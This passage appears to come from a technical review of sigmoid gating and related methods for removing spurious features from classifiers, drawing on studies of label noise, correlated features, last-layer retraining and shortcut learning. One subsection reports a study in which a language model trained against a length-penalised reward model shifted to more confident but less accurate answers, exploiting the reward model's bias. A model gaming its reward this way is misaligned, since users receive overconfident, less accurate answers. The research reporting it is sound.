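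In an appendix to the *FiLoRA* paper, Chung and colleagues check the proxy labels, which a frozen model guesses from restricted cues such as a poster's colours, against the true labels. The two agreed at a rate of 0.68 for film genres, and 0.61 and 0.59 for the two sets of emotion recordings. They conclude that the method works with imperfect supervision.

When the two labels agree, instructions to use spurious evidence and instructions to use core evidence train the model towards the same answer, so only about a third to two fifths of the examples can teach the gates to tell the instructions apart. The labels may agree because the poster really predicts the genre, or because the labelling model used evidence it was supposed to ignore. Only the second is an error, and the agreement rates cannot separate the two. The rates also do not show how the gates would respond to worse labels. Gates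 for core groups moved further on the film data (0.42), where agreement was highest, than on the recordings with the lowest agreement (0.35), but those data sets also differ in subject, medium and underlying model.

*SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of noise more directly. It classifies photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, with the presence of a ruler as the spurious feature. An expert labels ten images from each combination of diagnosis and ruler presence. A frozen image network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the method averages the lists for the labelled images to get one prototype for "ruler" and one for "no ruler". Every other image gets the label of the more similar prototype. A small trained network then pulls together the representations of images with the same diagnosis, most strongly when they come from the same patient and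 differ only in the ruler label.

Nadir and colleagues corrupted either the expert's labels or the estimated labels, at the same rate in every combination of diagnosis and ruler. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Labels | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No added errors | 65.0 | 80.3 |
| 10% of expert labels wrong | 64.0 | 80.3 |
| 20% of expert labels wrong | 58.9 | 79.2 |
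| 10% of estimated labels wrong | 60.8 | 81.2 |
| 20% of estimated labels wrong | 54.7 | 80.0 |
| Simple reweighted classifier | 58.6 | 74.8 |

Wrong estimated labels lower worst-group accuracy by up to ten points but leave average accuracy almost unchanged, so a developer who watched only the average would not notice the damage. Nadir and colleagues say the method stays above the simple classifier under moderate corruption, but it falls below that classifier when 20% of the estimated labels are wrong. The comparison is a little unfair to their method, because the simple classifier also uses estimated ruler labels and its labels were not corrupted. The figures are also imprecise. Worst-group accuracy varied by about four points between runs, and the smallest test group has only 27 images, so a single image changes its accuracy by 3.7 points.

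Expert errors did less harm, probably because of the averaging. If 20% of the labels on each side are swapped, each prototype becomes 80% the right average and 20% the other. The difference between the prototypes shrinks to 60% of its former size but keeps roughly the same direction, so most images still get the right label. Unbalanced errors, such as an expert overlooking rulers mainly in malignant images, would also change the direction.

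In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a language model's judgements of latents. They had GPT-4o-mini decide which latents of a sparse autoencoder are relevant to detecting toxic text. Their method finds relevant latents that the training data never activate, generates examples that activate them, and trains on those examples. They then flipped 10% or 20% of the relevance labels at random, which creates both false flags and misses. The new list of target latents overlapped with the original by 82% and 67% respectively (the number of shared latents divided by the number on at least one list). The area under the precision-recall curve for toxicity detection fell only from 62.6 to 61.6 and 59.7, compared with 50.6 when latents were chosen at random.

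This tolerance probably does not carry over to gates, because a false flag on a gate takes evidence away from the model, while one in this method adds some irrelevant training examples. The result is better evidence that a language model's labels remain informative despite some noise than that gates can tolerate errors.

Li and colleagues also had two graduate students check a sample of the latents that GPT-4o-mini had marked as relevant to toxicity. Both students agreed with the model on 84% of them and disagreed on 5%, and the other 11% were unclear or disputed. In the worked example, only 69% of the flags are correct. The students saw only latents that the model had flagged, so the audit measures false flags but not how many relevant latents the model missed.

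Ghitu and colleagues provide the best comparison of false flags with misses. They train image classifiers with masks that mark the irrelevant pixels, and penalise the model for being sensitive to those pixels. They corrupted the masks in four ways:

- enlarging them, so that they also cover core pixels
- shrinking them, so that they miss some spurious pixels
- shifting them slightly
- moving them far from the right place

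Enlarging the masks reduced worst-group accuracy the most, and shrinking them hardly affected it. Shifted and misplaced masks fell in between. False flags therefore did more harm than misses, which suggests that a gate should stay open when it is unclear whether its feature is spurious. But a shrunken mask still covers part of the shortcut, whereas a missed feature in the worked example has no penalty. And with two older methods, accuracy fell at almost the same rate whichever way the masks were wrong.

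### Averaging and waiting

Averaging the signal over many batches removes the trap in the false-alarm example. If c is a running average that gives each new batch a weight of 1%, an alarm of 10 adds only 0.1 to it. Even with an alarm in every hundredth batch, the penalty never rises above about 0.08, which is less than the benefit of 0.1, so the gate opens regardless of when the alarms come. Averaging also slows the response, since the average needs about 70 batches to move halfway to a new value.

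A developer can also collect several verdicts from the judge before closing a gate. Suppose each verdict is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, and a gate closes only if at least three out of five verdicts are against it. The majority is then wrong less than 1% of the time. In the example with 100 features, the expected number of false flags falls from 8 to 0.7, and the expected number of misses from 2 to 0.2.

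Assuming independence is optimistic, because five replies from one language model are likely to contain the same mistakes. Using more batches also won't correct a statistic that is biased in every batch. Waiting gives the rest of the model time to learn the shortcut, a problem Zhou and colleagues found with pruning after full training. A short delay is reasonable, but a rule against reopening gates is safe only once the verdicts have stopped changing.

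### Weighting the penalty by confidence

If the judge reports a confidence c between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, a gate shuts when λ is larger than m/c. To shut a strong shortcut with m = 0.30 and c = 0.9, λ has to be above 0.33. At that value, a strong useful feature with m = 0.10 stays open if its c is below 0.30, so the weighting can keep it open when the judge flags it with low confidence. A weak useful feature with m = 0.02 stays open only if its c is below 0.06, so the judge has to be almost certain it is harmless.

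Confidence weighting can also make results worse if the confidence is inaccurate. *LLM-Lasso*, a method for linear models, penalises features less when a language model rates them as more important. This closely resembles a gate penalty on the effective weight. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026) tested LLM-Lasso in simulations that varied how well the ratings matched the truly relevant features. With poor ratings, the method did worse than its baseline, which doesn't use ratings.

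Cross-validation chooses how much weight the ratings get, and it can guard against bad ratings by reducing the method to an ordinary lasso. But the simulations suggest that ratings of moderate quality can mislead cross-validation, so that it keeps using them when it should not. Spurious features would make the choice harder still, because a model whose judge failed to flag the shortcut would predict better on ordinary held-out data. Choosing the weight requires data in which the shortcut's usual relation to the label does not hold.

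### Testing each flagged feature

Another remedy is to test each flagged feature before closing its gate, by shuffling its values among examples. On examples that break the usual pattern between shortcut and label, shuffling a feature should reduce accuracy only if the feature is useful. On ordinary validation data the test is misleading, because shuffling a strong shortcut also reduces accuracy.

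In the worked example, this takes 26 tests and no retraining. The main requirement is enough examples. If shuffling changes whether the prediction is correct for 20% of them and lowers accuracy by 10 points, about 80 examples are enough to make the drop twice its standard error. If shuffling changes correctness for only 5% and lowers accuracy by 1 point, it takes about 2,000. Examples that break the pattern are often rare, so the test can save strong useful features from suppression but will often be inconclusive for weak ones.

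Testing only the flagged features leaves the two missed ones undiscovered. Testing the other 74 as well would find some of them, but at a 5% false-alarm rate it would also make three or four of the 72 useful features in that group look spurious.

### Guidance that does not trust raw saliency

Some judges use saliency, usually the gradient of the output with respect to a feature, to classify whether a model uses that feature. The result can be badly wrong. Suppose a shortcut s is always 0 or 1 and the model's output is σ(20(s − 0.5)). The gradient is about 0.0009 at both values, yet changing s from 0 to 1 moves the output from almost 0 to almost 1. A judge based only on the gradient would wrongly classify s as unused.

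An established way to train with masks penalises exactly this gradient. With M for the mask, which is 1 at irrelevant pixels and 0 at relevant ones, the penalty is λ‖M ⊙ ∇f(x)‖². Ghitu and colleagues replace it with the largest gradient that any small change to the masked pixels can produce:

λ max ‖M ⊙ ∇f(x + M ⊙ ξ)‖, over all changes ξ of size at most ε.

In the example, with ε = 0.5, the penalty would detect the gradient of 5 halfway between the two values. If the masked gradient is at most δ everywhere in this range, changing the masked pixels by up to ε changes the output by at most δε. A small penalty limits how much the shortcut can change the output, whereas a small gradient at one point does not.

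Finding the exact maximum takes too much computation for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it in three ways: by sampling random changes, by using gradients to search for the worst change, and by computing an upper bound from the range of values each neuron can take. They compared these approximations with the ordinary penalty on two image tasks. In the first, each handwritten digit has a grey patch in one corner, and the patch's shade indicates the digit only in training. In the second, about half of the benign skin lesions have a coloured patch beside them, and only the images with patches have masks. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

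| Training | Digits | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.4 | 51.7 |
| Gradient penalty at the image itself | 85.4 | 63.0 |
| Largest gradient, random sampling | 88.9 | 78.2 |
| Largest gradient, worst-case search | 89.5 | 66.7 |
| Largest gradient, upper bound | 94.7 | 71.5 |

All three versions beat the ordinary penalty on both tasks, although the upper-bound version varied by about nine points between runs on the skin lesions. On the digits, the upper-bound version also kept its accuracy when most of the masks were missing, which is why Ghitu and colleagues advise putting effort into making masks accurate rather than making many of them. However, it lost accuracy fastest when the researchers changed the size of the network, and it did not scale to the larger networks they tested. Sampling scales, but every sampled change needs another forward and backward pass for each image.

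The method has no gates, but a gate's judgement signal could also measure the largest gradient over a range of feature values. That gradient shows only how much the model uses a feature, so the signal would still need a mask or some other way to identify spurious features.

In the same experiments, the older methods kept almost the same worst-group accuracy on the digits however many masks the researchers removed, provided the weight decay stayed at its usual value. When the weight decay changed, their accuracy fell quickly. Their apparent tolerance of missing masks came mostly from the weight decay. A noise test on gates should therefore include a run with no judgement signal, to check that the signal provides a benefit that errors could reduce.

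## What happens when useful and spurious features are correlated

The worked examples of errors in judgement treated each feature's contribution to the prediction as independent, which is rarely true of spurious features. They usually correlate with the core features as well as with the label, so closing one gate changes how the model uses the features behind the others. Most of the evidence on this comes from research on removing features in general, and only part of it applies to sigmoid gates.

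### Two correlated inputs

Suppose a model has a core input x₁ and a spurious input x₂. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. The label is y = x₁. With both gates open and unlimited data, least squares gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 0.

If a mistaken judgement closes the gate on x₁, the model has to predict from x₂ alone. With weight w on x₂, its squared error is

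E[(x₁ − w x₂)²] = 1 − 2wρ + w²,

which is smallest at w = ρ, where it equals 1 − ρ². At ρ = 0.8, the spurious input therefore takes a weight of 0.8, and the model loses 36% of the useful signal. That may look tolerable on the training data. Where the correlation disappears, however, the error is 1 + ρ² = 1.64, which is worse than always predicting 0. Where it reverses to −0.8, the error is 2.92.

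Correlation also makes this mistake more likely. Suppose each gate can only be fully open or fully closed, and the judge flags x₁ but misses x₂. Without x₂ in the model, closing the gate on x₁ would raise the error by 1, so the gate would stay open unless λ exceeded 1. With x₂ available as a substitute, closing the gate raises the error by only 0.36, so it closes for any λ above 0.36.

Closing the gate on x₂ instead changes nothing, because its weight was already 0. This case is a little too easy because x₂ adds no information during training, whereas a shortcut in the strict sense does. Suppose instead that the best prediction in training is 0.6x₁ + 0.5x₂. On average x₂ equals 0.8x₁, so x₁ alone predicts the label with a weight of 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1. Suppose also that x₁ still predicts the label with a weight of 1 in deployment, where x₂ is unrelated to everything else.

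| Model | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Extra squared error in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gates open | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Spurious gate shut, other weight unchanged | 0.6 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Spurious gate shut, model retrained | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

With unlimited data, closing the spurious feature's gate does no harm in deployment, provided the rest of the model can adjust. But it raises the training error, by 0.09 in this example, and the penalty on a soft gate must outweigh that increase for the gate to close.

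### Why removal can cost accuracy when data are limited

Removing the right feature can still hurt when a model has more features than training examples. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, proved this for linear models without noise. In their setting, the label and the spurious feature s are both weighted sums of the core features z:

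y = θ·z, s = β·z.

The spurious feature adds no information beyond z, and deleting it leaves z intact. Many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the analysis assumes that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent does in such models.

In their simplest example, y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and s = z₁ + αz₂. There is one training example, with z = (1, 0), so s = 1 and y = 2. Without s, the smallest weights that fit are 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂. With s, they are 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, so the prediction is z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂. Removing s therefore changes the effective weight on z₂ from α to 0, although the training data contain no information about z₂'s effect. The true weight is 2, so removing s increases the error whenever α is between 0 and 4.

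In general, the weight on s is

w = θᵀΠβ / (1 + βᵀΠβ),

where Π projects onto the directions that the training examples cover. Removing s does harm if s relates to the label in the uncovered directions much as it does in the covered ones, and w is not too large. Groups of people or images can vary in different uncovered directions, so the same removal can help one group and harm another.

Balancing the data does not prevent this. In one of Khani and Liang's examples, θ = (1, 0, 1, 0) and β = (1, 1, −1, −1). The training examples are (1, 0, 0, 0) with label 1 and (0, 1, 0, 0) with label 0. Since s is 1 for both, it carries no information about the label. The model learns to predict z₁ without s, and ⅔z₁ − ⅓z₂ + ⅓s with it. On the test points (0, −2, 1, −4) and (−1, −1, 1, −4), where s is again 1 and the labels are again 1 and 0, the model with s predicts both labels exactly and the model without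 it is off by 1 on both. Khani and Liang instead use the test points (0, 2, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 1), which have the same s and labels, and there the model without s does better. The relation between s and the label is therefore not enough to determine whether removing s will help.

Fixing a gate at exactly 0 on an input column removes that column, so these results apply to it. A partly open gate has an intermediate effect. In the first example, if the gate on s is fixed at g, the smallest weights that fit give s an effective weight of 2g² / (1 + g²), which is 1 at g = 1, 0.4 at g = 0.5 and 0.02 at g = 0.1.

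The experiments used small labelled sets of 1,000 images or 500 comments. The first task was to read the left of two handwritten digits. The spurious feature was the right digit's label, which matched the left digit's label in 90% of pairs. The second task was to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph wears lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. The third was to detect toxic comments, with identity terms such as "gay" or "black" as the spurious features. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

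| Data and group | With spurious feature | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, all | 92.7 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Digits, labels match | 96.6 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| Digits, labels differ | 53.4 | 64.1 | 56.7 |
| Photographs, all | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 85.4 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| Earrings only | 33.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Lipstick only | 79.6 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
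| Both | 95.0 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| Comments, all | 90.1 | 89.0 | 89.6 |

Removing the spurious feature lowered average accuracy by about one point or less, but raised worst-group accuracy by 10.7 points on the digits and 25.8 on the photographs. When the researchers set the spurious feature to its most damaging value for each example, the accuracy of models that kept it fell to 47.3% on the digits, 66.7% on the photographs and 74.9% on the comments. The loss in average accuracy from removal shrank as the number of labelled digits grew, as the theory predicts. The results are therefore more a reason to be careful about closing a gate when the data set is small than a reason to keep spurious features.

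Self-training aims to recover the lost accuracy with unlabelled data. The model that uses the spurious feature labels the unlabelled examples, and a second model learns from the true and predicted labels without seeing the feature. Khani and Liang proved that, in the linear setting, the second model makes the same predictions as the first because it learns from the unlabelled data how to reconstruct s from z. Self-training recovered most or all of the lost average accuracy on the images and about half on the comments. On the digits, however, it lost 7.4 of the 10.7 points that removal had gained on mismatched pairs, probably because the predicted labels reflect the shortcut and the second model can still see the right-hand digit.

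Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. In another example, a model uses one core feature and two spurious features, and each spurious feature has a weight of ⅔. Removing one raises the weight on the other to 1. On the photographs, Khani and Liang compared a model that had both hair colour and earrings as spurious features with one that had only earrings. Removing hair colour lowered accuracy on people with only the earrings feature from 37.0% to 33.3%.

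### When one gate controls both

So far, each gate has controlled either a core feature or a spurious one. Inside a network, a single coordinate often encodes both, so its gate scales both by the same factor.

Suppose two latents carry h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is the core feature and x₂ the spurious one, and the classifier uses h₁ + 0.2h₂ = 1.2x₁ + 0.8x₂. A gate of 0.2 on h₁ changes this to 0.2h₁ + 0.2h₂ = 0.4x₁, which removes the spurious feature but also cuts the core feature's weight by two thirds. Retraining the later weights would restore the core feature's weight, since h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁. Deciding which latents to gate is harder, because a judge who tests each latent for traces of the spurious feature would flag both, and closing both gates would remove the core feature completely.

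Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) examined several methods for removing unwanted concepts in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. One of them, null-space projection, trains a linear probe to predict the concept from a network's internal features, deletes the direction the probe uses, and repeats. They proved that this can damage the core features even under favourable conditions, when core and unwanted features occupy separate coordinates and the unwanted ones alone identify the concept perfectly. The probe is trained to maximise the margin between its two classes, so it gives some weight to the core features if they also help separate the examples nearest the boundary.

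As an invented example, let m be a core feature and p the unwanted one, and suppose the probe settles on the direction 0.6m + 0.8p. Deleting that direction replaces m with

m − 0.6(0.6m + 0.8p) = 0.64m − 0.48p.

The removal has made a classifier that used only m depend on p as well, which is the dependence it was meant to prevent. A second projection along the remaining direction would remove everything that is left.

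To test this, Kumar and colleagues began with classifiers trained not to use the concept, so a sound method should have left them unchanged. They used a synthetic text task and three real ones, including detecting contradictions between sentences, with negation as the unwanted concept. On the synthetic task, repeated projection eventually reduced accuracy to chance, and did so faster when the label and concept were more strongly correlated. On the contradiction task, accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation except zero. Stopping early could also leave a classifier more dependent on the concept. In one synthetic run, when accuracy first dropped, changing the concept moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal. Adversarial training, which penalises features from which a second network can predict the concept, also made a classifier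 that had not used the concept start to use it.

A gate doesn't rotate or mix coordinates, so closing the gate on p in the example would leave m untouched. The danger is in using the probe as the judgement signal. If c_j were the size of the probe's weight, m would get a penalty of 0.6 and p one of 0.8, although m is entirely core. *EXPOSE* and *SAEBench* both use a trained classifier to select latents, so they could make this error when label and shortcut are correlated. Kumar and colleagues recommend applying the method to a model that ignores the shortcut and checking whether the model changes. This check would work equally well for gates.

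### Retraining the last layer

The main alternative to gating is to leave the features unchanged and change how the model combines them. In last-layer retraining, a developer trains the network normally, then freezes everything except the final linear layer and retrains that layer on a small balanced set, in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The weights can grow, shrink or change sign, whereas a gate can only shrink a feature. In the example with h₁ and h₂, the final layer could learn equal weights and recover x₁ exactly. This method doesn't require judging individual features, but someone has to know the shortcut well enough to collect balanced examples, which the fully paired MRI training set lacks.

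Last-layer retraining has trouble when the final features mix core and spurious information too thoroughly. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) traced much of this mixing in image networks to global average pooling. A convolutional network produces a grid of values for each channel, one per image region, and global average pooling replaces the grid with its mean. If a channel responds to the bird in one region and the water in another, the mean combines both responses.

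They measured the mixing on images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph. The photograph determines the label, and the digit is the shortcut. They swapped one half of the image for the same half of another image, recorded how much the output changed, and computed

core effect = change from swapping the photograph / sum of the changes from swapping each half.

Whole channels scored around 50%, but single positions within a channel often scored close to 0% or 100%, so the two kinds of information were still separate before pooling. For the final prediction, the core effect was 69.9% with standard training and 81.6% after last-layer retraining. Retraining the last convolutional layer as well raised it only to 85.7%.

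Their remedy replaces the plain mean with a weighted one, using a small attention module to compute the weights from the image. They then train the module and the last layer together on balanced data. The core effect rose to 95.2%, close to the 95.6% for a network trained without the shortcut. The next table gives accuracy on examples that break the usual correlation.

| Data | Standard training | Last layer retrained | Attention and last layer retrained |
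|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with photographs | 67.5 | 75.6 | 79.0 |
| Dogs on artificial backgrounds | 89.2 | 94.6 | 98.6 |
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 67.4 | 73.3 | 74.6 |
| Four kinds of animal | 39.8 | 63.2 | 67.1 |
| Faces | 90.8 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Cars in cities | 73.0 | 87.1 | 89.7 |

The attention module consistently improved last-layer retraining, but only by 1.2 to 4.0 points. It gave no real advantage on coloured MNIST, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

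The attention weights resemble gates computed for each input, but they were trained on balanced data, without a judgement signal or gate penalty. The result suggests that sigmoid gates in an image network should act on regions before pooling, where they could treat bird and water separately. A gate on a channel after pooling acts on both together.

### When the network never learned the core feature

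Both gating and last-layer retraining assume that the network has learned the core feature somewhere. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) show in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that a strong shortcut can prevent the network from learning it.

Each example in their model is a list of d entries, all +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, so it is +1 when the first two entries differ and −1 when they match. Neither entry predicts the label by itself, which makes the core feature hard to learn. The third entry, x₃, is an easy shortcut because it equals the label in all but a small fraction q of the examples. They train a two-layer network on these data with ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

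The shortcut grows exponentially at first and soon determines the predictions. The network then classifies most examples correctly and with high confidence, so they contribute very little to the gradient and provide almost no signal for learning the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if q shrinks fast enough as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that follow the shortcut and 0% on examples that break it. This happens even when the data would be sufficient to learn the core feature if the shortcut were absent.

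The proof covers only this extreme case. In simulations with 100 entries and a larger fixed q, the core feature did emerge later in training, although the network never forgot the shortcut. A simplified analysis of a single neuron indicates how much the exceptions matter. Once the shortcut has stopped growing, the core feature grows at the rate

R = 2q(1 − q) log((1 − q)/q).

R is about 0.40 when 10% of examples break the shortcut, 0.09 when 1% do, and 0.014 when 0.1% do. From the same starting point, learning the core feature would therefore take roughly 29 times as long at 0.1% as at 10%.

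The experiments did not include gates, but the mechanism affects when the gate on a spurious feature should close. If it closes at the end of training, the rest of the network may contain little of the core feature, and accuracy could fall to near chance. If it closes early, the easy examples are no longer easy, so the core feature gets a useful gradient again. Closing it early conflicts with the advice to delay the gate penalty until the other weights have grown only when the penalty is uniform or the judgement of which features are spurious is unreliable. The delay protects useful features from a penalty they should not receive, and if c is 0 for every core feature, an early penalty cannot close their gates.

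One result supports gating after training. When the simulated networks learned both features, each hidden neuron carried mainly the core feature or mainly the shortcut, so gates on these neurons could shut off the shortcut without much damage.

### Removing shortcuts from a language model

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied text classifiers and found that removing shortcuts greatly reduced the worst group's accuracy on one task and raised it on another. They had a language model propose possible shortcuts as short programs that test a text for a pattern, and kept the patterns that correlated with a label. To check whether the classifier used each pattern, they edited texts to remove it while preserving the meaning.

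They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, on two tasks. One was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcuts here include shared words, which suggest that it follows, and negation, which suggests contradiction. The other task was to detect toxic comments, where mentions of groups such as Muslims or black people act as shortcuts. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. Linear erasure deletes the directions associated with the shortcuts from the internal features. The method in the last row trains the main model alongside a small one that receives only the shortcuts, which encourages the main model to learn what the shortcuts cannot explain.

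| Method | BERT, sentence pairs | RoBERTa, sentence pairs | BERT, comments | RoBERTa, comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.1 | 71.3 | 59.0 | 55.7 |
| Linear erasure | 35.2 | 71.3 | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| Last layer retrained | 37.9 | 70.9 | 71.8 | 72.1 |
| Whole network retrained | 68.6 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 71.8 |
| Trained with a shortcut-only model | 71.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 | 64.9 |

The collapse occurs only with BERT on sentence pairs. RoBERTa has no similar drop, and last-layer retraining is the best method on the comments for both models. The worst group for sentence pairs has only 87 examples, and the two collapsed scores varied by about 8 to 11 points between runs, but the drops of 24 and 27 points are too large to dismiss as noise.

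A second measurement helps explain the collapse. Ravuru and Srivastava measured how much BERT's predictions changed when they edited the shortcuts out of the sentence pairs. Retraining the last layer reduced this effect by 62.3%, and retraining the whole network reduced it by 61.9%. Although these reductions were nearly the same, retraining the last layer scored only 37.9% on the worst group, while retraining the whole network scored 68.6%. A likely reason is that BERT's final features mix shortcuts with core information, and only changes to earlier layers can separate them. The measurement doesn't prove this, because a less confident classifier would also respond less to the edits. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the shortcuts are spread across all three labels in a way that a new last layer cannot correct.

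In their test on film reviews, the correlated feature was really core. Words such as "terrible" and "excellent" correlated strongly with the rating, but editing them out hardly changed BERT's predictions. When the researchers erased these patterns anyway, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%, because the erased directions carried much of the sentiment. Retraining the last layer lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

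None of these methods is a learned gate. Hard gates on BERT's final features would have the same problem as last-layer retraining, because useful and spurious information is mixed in those features. They would also be less able to correct it, since they can only keep or drop each feature, not reweight it. The sentence-pair result is therefore a reason for caution about hard gates. Gates trained with the whole network are closer to the methods that succeeded.

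### When one bias replaces another

In reinforcement learning, correcting one bias can also change what the model does. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied reward models, many of which favour long answers. They trained a small language model with a length penalty,

corrected reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens)/100,

using λ = 0, 4 and 8 and four runs for each. As λ rose to 8, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The confidence that the model expressed rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

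Lamparth and colleagues explain that optimisation moved from length to a correlated feature that the reward model also favours. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models tend to prefer confident answers. Accuracy may also have fallen partly because shorter answers leave less room to work out a fact. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

This differs from the substitution that Khani and Liang found, where the weight on the remaining shortcut increased. Here the reward model's treatment of confidence can stay the same while the language model changes its answers to exploit it. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the true reward of every answer is known. A test has to use answers the language model gives after training on the corrected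 reward and track other likely biases in them. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported all the evidence this requires.

The experiment applied the length penalty to the reward, so it did not test gates. Gating a reward model's length latent would leave the same weakness, because a policy could still exploit the latents for confidence and flattery. An ordinary classifier is safer in this respect because it can't change its own inputs.

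### When finding the core feature is computationally hard

Even when the data contain enough information to identify the core feature, finding it may take too much computation. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, constructed problems where an exhaustive search needs only a moderate number of examples but takes exponential time. They proved that any fast algorithm for these problems would also find a hidden combination of a few inputs among many, a task they assume to be hard. Two environments are enough to construct such a problem.

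The result depends on that assumption and concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that typical data sets are this hard. It also says less about gates than its title might suggest. The construction adds one spurious input to the hidden problem,

W = μ_e Y + noise,

where μ_e differs between environments. Comparing how W varies with the label in each environment would expose it quickly, and a gate could then shut it off. The hard part is to learn the core feature from the inputs that remain. A gate can stop a model from using a shortcut, but it can't make the alternative easy to learn.

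Zhou and colleagues also analysed easier cases, in which the environments shift the spurious features in sufficiently varied directions. The number of examples needed to find the core features is then proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how much the environments differ. Halving γ quadruples the number of examples needed, so a few varied hospitals can be more useful than many similar ones.

### What defenders of gates can reply

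Many of these failures may come from gating units that mix useful and spurious features. The features can be separated first, for example with a sparse autoencoder or by acting on image regions before pooling. The rise in core effect from 81.6% to 95.2% supports this explanation, because the attention module suppressed the shortcut by acting where the useful and spurious features were still separate. The argument is weaker for a shortcut like field strength, which has no location of its own in the image.

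Another remedy is to put one gate on a whole group of coordinates that appear to carry the same shortcut. Suppose n latents are exact copies of a shortcut, any one of them reduces the task loss by 0.30, and the others then add nothing. If each latent has its own on/off gate and each open gate adds a penalty of λ, one open gate is enough to keep the shortcut, so it survives unless λ exceeds 0.30. If the latents share one gate whose penalty is the sum of the individual penalties, keeping the shortcut adds a penalty of nλ, so the gate shuts once λ exceeds 0.30/n. With ten copies, the threshold falls from 0.30 to 0.03. This calculation assumes that later weights cannot compensate for a low gate.

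A shared gate also reduces the damage from missed features. If the judge flags most of a group, closing the shared gate also removes the members that the judge overlooked, so the model cannot move its weight to them. But if one of the ten latents also carries core information, the shared gate removes that too. *FiLoRA* uses adapter groups with this structure, but does not test them at different levels of correlation between core and spurious features.
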